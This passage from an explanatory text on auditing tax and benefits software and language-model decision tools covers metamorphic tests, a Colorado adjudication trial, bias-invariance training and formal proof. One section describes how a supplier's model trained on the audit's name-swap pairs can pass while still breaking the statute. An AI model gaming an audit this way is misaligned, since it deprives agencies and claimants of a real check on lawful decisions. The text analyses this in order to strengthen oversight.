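$$I > 56{,}844 \;\Longrightarrow\; F(I, c) = F(I, 0)$$

Only the blindness relation is a sensitivity test, and it is a weak one. The other two are invariance tests that apply under a legal condition, because the credit is relevant only below the limit.

For each relation, the researchers' tool spent 15 minutes generating random taxpayers and altering them, concentrating on those whose refunds had deviated furthest from the rule. It ignored differences of up to a dollar. The table gives averages over ten runs and includes a fourth relation, that married people filing separately could not receive the credit.

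| Relation | Failures, 2020 version | Failures, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness or age over 65 | 0 of 36,255 | 0 of 32,456 |
| No credit above the income limit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| No credit when filing separately | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 |
| Small medical expenses have no effect | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |

The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. The 2020 version gave couples the credit without checking their income, and it also gave the credit to people filing separately. The 2021 version passed the test for separate filers only because the law had changed to let them claim the credit, not because anyone had repaired the code. In Australia, by contrast, a change in the law had made correct software unlawful.

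To explain the failures, the researchers trained a small decision tree to separate failed cases from passed ones. In the tree for medical expenses, the failures occurred when people chose to itemise their deductions and entered more than $13,487. The researchers suspect that a recent update, which let users make that choice, did not cover every case.

A program that gave every taxpayer a refund of zero would satisfy all 16 relations. Most require only that one refund equal another, or be at least or at most as large, and the two that compare four taxpayers require only that one difference be at least as large as another. To catch such a program, a tester needs a strict relation, such as one requiring that the blind taxpayer receive a larger refund. This relation holds only if the taxpayer would otherwise owe some tax that the deduction can reduce, so the tester has to choose files in which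 the law requires a difference.

The $56,844 limit also applies only to couples with three or more children. Smaller families have lower limits, so testing the relation would not reveal a mistake in those limits.

### Getting the amount right

A program can satisfy even a strict relation and still calculate the wrong amount. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single person with a taxable income of $20,000. The tax is 10% of the first $11,600 and 12% of the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything would calculate $2,400 but still pass a test that higher earners pay more.

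The paper proposes comparing how fast the tax rises at different incomes. The correct tax rises by $500 as income goes from $5,000 to $10,000, and by $600 as it goes from $20,000 to $25,000. The faulty program adds $600 both times, so it fails a test that requires a higher rate in the second range. One relation in the paper, as printed, doesn't catch this fault. It requires two rates to differ by less than 0.12, and a flat tax passes because its rates are equal. A separate test that uses incomes on both sides of a tax threshold is more useful.

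A program with rates of 10% and 13% would also pass that comparison. When the rule is exact, the tester should also calculate the correct answers for some files and compare the program's answers with them.

### Pairing the tests

Suppose a council pays a £200 heating grant to any household with a monthly income of £1,500 or less. A language model reads the file and decides whether the household qualifies. The tester can pair each invariance test with a sensitivity test on the same document.

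| Document | Invariance test: result must stay the same | Sensitivity test: result must change |
|---|---|---|
| Only payslip, for £1,480 | Change the name from Marsh to Yusuf | Raise the pay to £1,520, so the grant becomes a refusal |
| Letter saying that a second job has ended | Put the same facts in clumsier English | Say that the second job continues at £300 a month, so the grant becomes a refusal |
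| Second payslip, for £300 | Move it from the front of the file to the back | Lower it to £10, so the refusal becomes a grant |

The first payslip stays in the file throughout. A system that refuses everyone or approves everyone passes all three invariance tests and fails all three sensitivity tests. A system that never reads the letter passes the test in which the letter is written in clumsy English, but fails the test in which the letter says that the job continues. Both tests alter the letter, so a system that passes both cannot have ignored it.

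The tester should also run the sensitivity test under both names, with incomes close to the limit. Suppose the system approves Marsh up to £1,500 but Yusuf only up to £1,450. If the tester compares incomes of £1,400 and £1,600, the system approves both women at £1,400, refuses both at £1,600, and passes the test. At £1,480, it would approve Marsh and refuse Yusuf. Files at exactly £1,500 and at £1,501 would also reveal a system that applied "less than £1,500" instead of "£1,500 or less".

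### Colorado's trial with real claims

Much administrative work has no formula to check the result against. An official who investigates why a claimant left a job must decide what to ask, and omitting a question can mean that nobody considers a required ground. For such cases, testers need people who know the work.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran such a trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. They trained small Llama models to suggest topics and draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators then worked through a sample of 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without.

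The trial produced 788 drafts. Six of the agency's quality reviewers made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, choosing the better one to send. They didn't know which drafts had involved the tool. The researchers also measured how long each draft took.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. The reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it. The adjudicators asked slightly more questions when they had the tool, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8. It seemed to help the two who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool and about as good with it, though two people are too few to generalise from.

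Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons with the questions staff had originally sent, and the originals in 31%. But they also preferred questions written by adjudicators working without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Without this control group, the agency might have drawn a different conclusion. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, under less pressure than usual, or more careful because they knew they were in a trial.

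The trial did not test eligibility decisions, so it can't show whether the tool led to more correct awards. The reviewers' preferences measure quality, not legality. The trial also did not include altered pairs. Since four adjudicators handled each claim, the researchers could have given two of them a version with a different name and compared the questions.

### How much should a pass change an agency's mind?

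Suppose an agency thinks it equally likely that a new system complies with the statute and that it does not. A compliant system would pass a name test 99% of the time, with the occasional failure coming from a badly edited pair. A non-compliant one would pass 90% of the time, because most ways of breaking a statute have nothing to do with names. After a pass, the probability that the system complies is

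$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.90} = 0.52$$

The agency has moved from 50% to 52%. If a fuller set of tests would let a non-compliant system through only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95$$

A pass is weak evidence that a system follows its statute if a non-compliant system would usually pass too. A non-compliant system fails the name test 10% of the time and a compliant one 1%, so a failure would raise the probability of non-compliance from 50% to 91%, while a pass would lower it only to about 48%.

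Running the name test on thousands more files would improve the agency's estimate of the flip rate, but it would hardly reduce the 90%, because the system that refuses everyone would pass on every file. To reduce that figure, the agency has to add tests that detect other kinds of fault.

The agency's confidence after testing also depends on its confidence beforehand. If most of a supplier's earlier systems had broken the rules, and the agency began only 20% confident that the new one follows its statute, passing the fuller set of tests would raise that confidence to 83%, not 95%.

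Nobody knows the true pass rate of non-compliant systems, but a tester can estimate it roughly by planting faults. For the heating grant, the tester could write a correct program and make 40 faulty copies. One might refuse every applicant, another might use the wrong limit, and another might skip the second payslip. If the tests catch 38 of the 40, the estimated pass rate for non-compliant systems is about 5%. Software engineers call this mutation testing. The estimate is probably too low, because people plant the faults they can think of, which their tests are also most likely to catch.

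### Training a model to be invariant

Developers can train a model to ignore an attribute. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports an attempt by researchers mostly at Meta. They used 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or white person, or a woman or a man. In 1,737 of the pairs, the difference should not have affected the answer.

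Developers commonly improve a language model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers, and then training the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. The reward model in this study scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher, on its own scale, when the request mentioned a white person or a man. Training with these biased scores made the language model more helpful and more biased.

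The most successful correction works as follows. The language model writes 16 answers to a request about a woman and 16 to the same request about a man. A program swaps the gendered words in the second set, so that both sets appear to be about a woman. The reward model scores both sets as answers to the request about the woman, and then the process runs the other way round. Training penalises any difference between the averages:

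$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar r(x, y) - \bar r(x, \tau(y'))\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar r(x', y') - \bar r(x', \tau(y))\big)^2$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two requests, $y$ and $y'$ are their answers, $\tau$ swaps the gendered words, and $\bar r$ is the average score. If the reward model gives higher scores to everything written for a man, both averages in the second bracket rise equally and the preference cancels out. The ordinary reward for helpfulness still applies alongside this penalty.

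Three other language models judged whether the free-text answers differed in substance or tone, assumed less ability, or made needless remarks about race or sex. The corrected model scored best and stayed about as helpful as one trained in the ordinary way. But every method in the study only slowed the growth of bias. Before this training, the model was more even-handed but also unhelpful, like a less extreme version of the system that refuses everyone.

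Another method made the model's next-word predictions similar for both versions of a request. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But when asked about the role of a female change management executive, the model described a champion of gender inclusion, while for a male executive it described an ordinary manager. An agency that buys a summarising tool therefore can't rely on a developer's multiple-choice results.

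The corrected model was also less sensitive to relevant differences. In a further experiment that added requests for which race or sex should affect the answer, it got fewer benchmark questions right than the ordinary model when the correct answer treated the groups differently. An agency that asks for an invariant model should therefore repeat its sensitivity tests after the correction.

### Why training weakens the test

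Suppose a supplier trains its model on pairs like Marsh and Yusuf until even a version that breaks the statute passes the name test 99% of the time. Compliant and non-compliant versions now pass equally often, so a pass leaves the agency's estimated probability of compliance unchanged at 50%. A model that passes may have stopped using origin, or it may have learned to ignore names while still reacting to a place of birth or a reference from a mosque.

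The remedy is to test the system on kinds of changes that were left out of its training. The study divided its data into four parts, trained each model on three and tested it on the fourth. This checks whether the training carries over to new requests, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of changes, because the fourth part contains the same two swaps as the others, Black for white and female for male.

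An agency needs to withhold entire kinds of change from the supplier. If the supplier trained the model on name changes, the agency could test changes to birthplaces, schools and details in letters, without showing the supplier the paired case files. Passing these tests would be better evidence than passing the name test, because a model that had only memorised the name swaps would probably fail them. Once the supplier has trained on the failures, the agency has to find new changes. This is not a reason to avoid the training, which may reduce real discrimination.

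### Removing excluded fields

If a scoring model receives 15 numbers and none of them is nationality, changing a nationality recorded elsewhere cannot change the score. This is true of every possible file, and testing a sample of altered pairs could not establish that. Removing a field also takes little work, and an outsider can check that it was removed by reading the list of inputs.

Deleting a field guarantees only that the system cannot use that field directly. It can still use proxies, such as those in the Dutch student grant profile. Removing an attribute from letters and interview notes is also much harder than deleting a column. A shorter list of inputs doesn't show that the system uses the remaining facts correctly, since a system with every field deleted would be perfectly invariant but would decide nothing on the merits.

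### Written rules

An agency can use an ordinary program to apply the rule for a housing benefit award or a heating grant. Lawyers can compare the program with the regulations line by line, and it can print its calculation, which helps if the agency has to give reasons. If a language model extracts the facts first, a name or a turn of phrase can still affect the result by causing extraction errors, as the extraction experiments with university admissions suggested.

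Somebody also has to write the program correctly. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues asked language models to turn American tax guidance into code. One typical mistake was to apply the highest tax rate to a person's whole income. A team of smaller models, with separate roles for interpreting the law, coding, reviewing and testing, reached a worst-case pass rate of 45% on complex tasks, compared with 9% to 15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone. Current models should do much better, but their code still needs checking.

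One check is to have two teams write the program separately and compare the two programs' answers, much as Escher and Banovic did in Pennsylvania. Any disagreement means at least one program is wrong. But if both teams misread the same clause, their programs will agree on the wrong answer. A correct program also goes out of date, as the Australian cancellations showed.

### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input at once. For the heating grant, a proof checker could confirm that the program pays whenever the recorded income is £1,500 or less and refuses whenever it is higher, whatever the applicant's name.

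Large programs are harder to prove correct. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues note that when researchers built a new compiler for the French tax code, they checked it by random search instead of formal proof. They did this because of the huge number of possible inputs, the rounding in computer arithmetic, and the changes the compiler makes to speed up the code. Many benefit rules are far smaller than a national tax code, so an agency could reasonably ask for a proof that a program follows them.

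The proof compares the program with a formal statement of the rule that a person has to derive from the statute. If that person misread the statute, the proof will confirm that the program follows the misreading. The proof also can't establish that a payslip is genuine or that the model read it correctly. Where a legal rule depends on whether somebody had a "reasonable excuse", there may be no formal statement that a court would accept.

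### Looking inside the model

If a language model makes the decision itself, researchers can examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a file. They might train a simple classifier to predict the claimant's origin from those numbers. Success would show only that the information is available, as with predicting origin from the file itself. For stronger evidence, researchers can change the activations that seem to represent origin, without changing the text, and check whether the decision changes.

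Changing the activations that represent a claimant's origin can reveal a dependence that altered pairs missed, such as one that several clues in a letter produce together. It might also show that the model reacts to origin only in borderline claims. But the researchers have to guess how the model represents origin, and if it does so in several ways, changing one of them may have no effect. The change can also disturb other information, such as the claimant's fluency in English, so the experiment needs controls, just as the name test does. The agency must have access to the activations as well.
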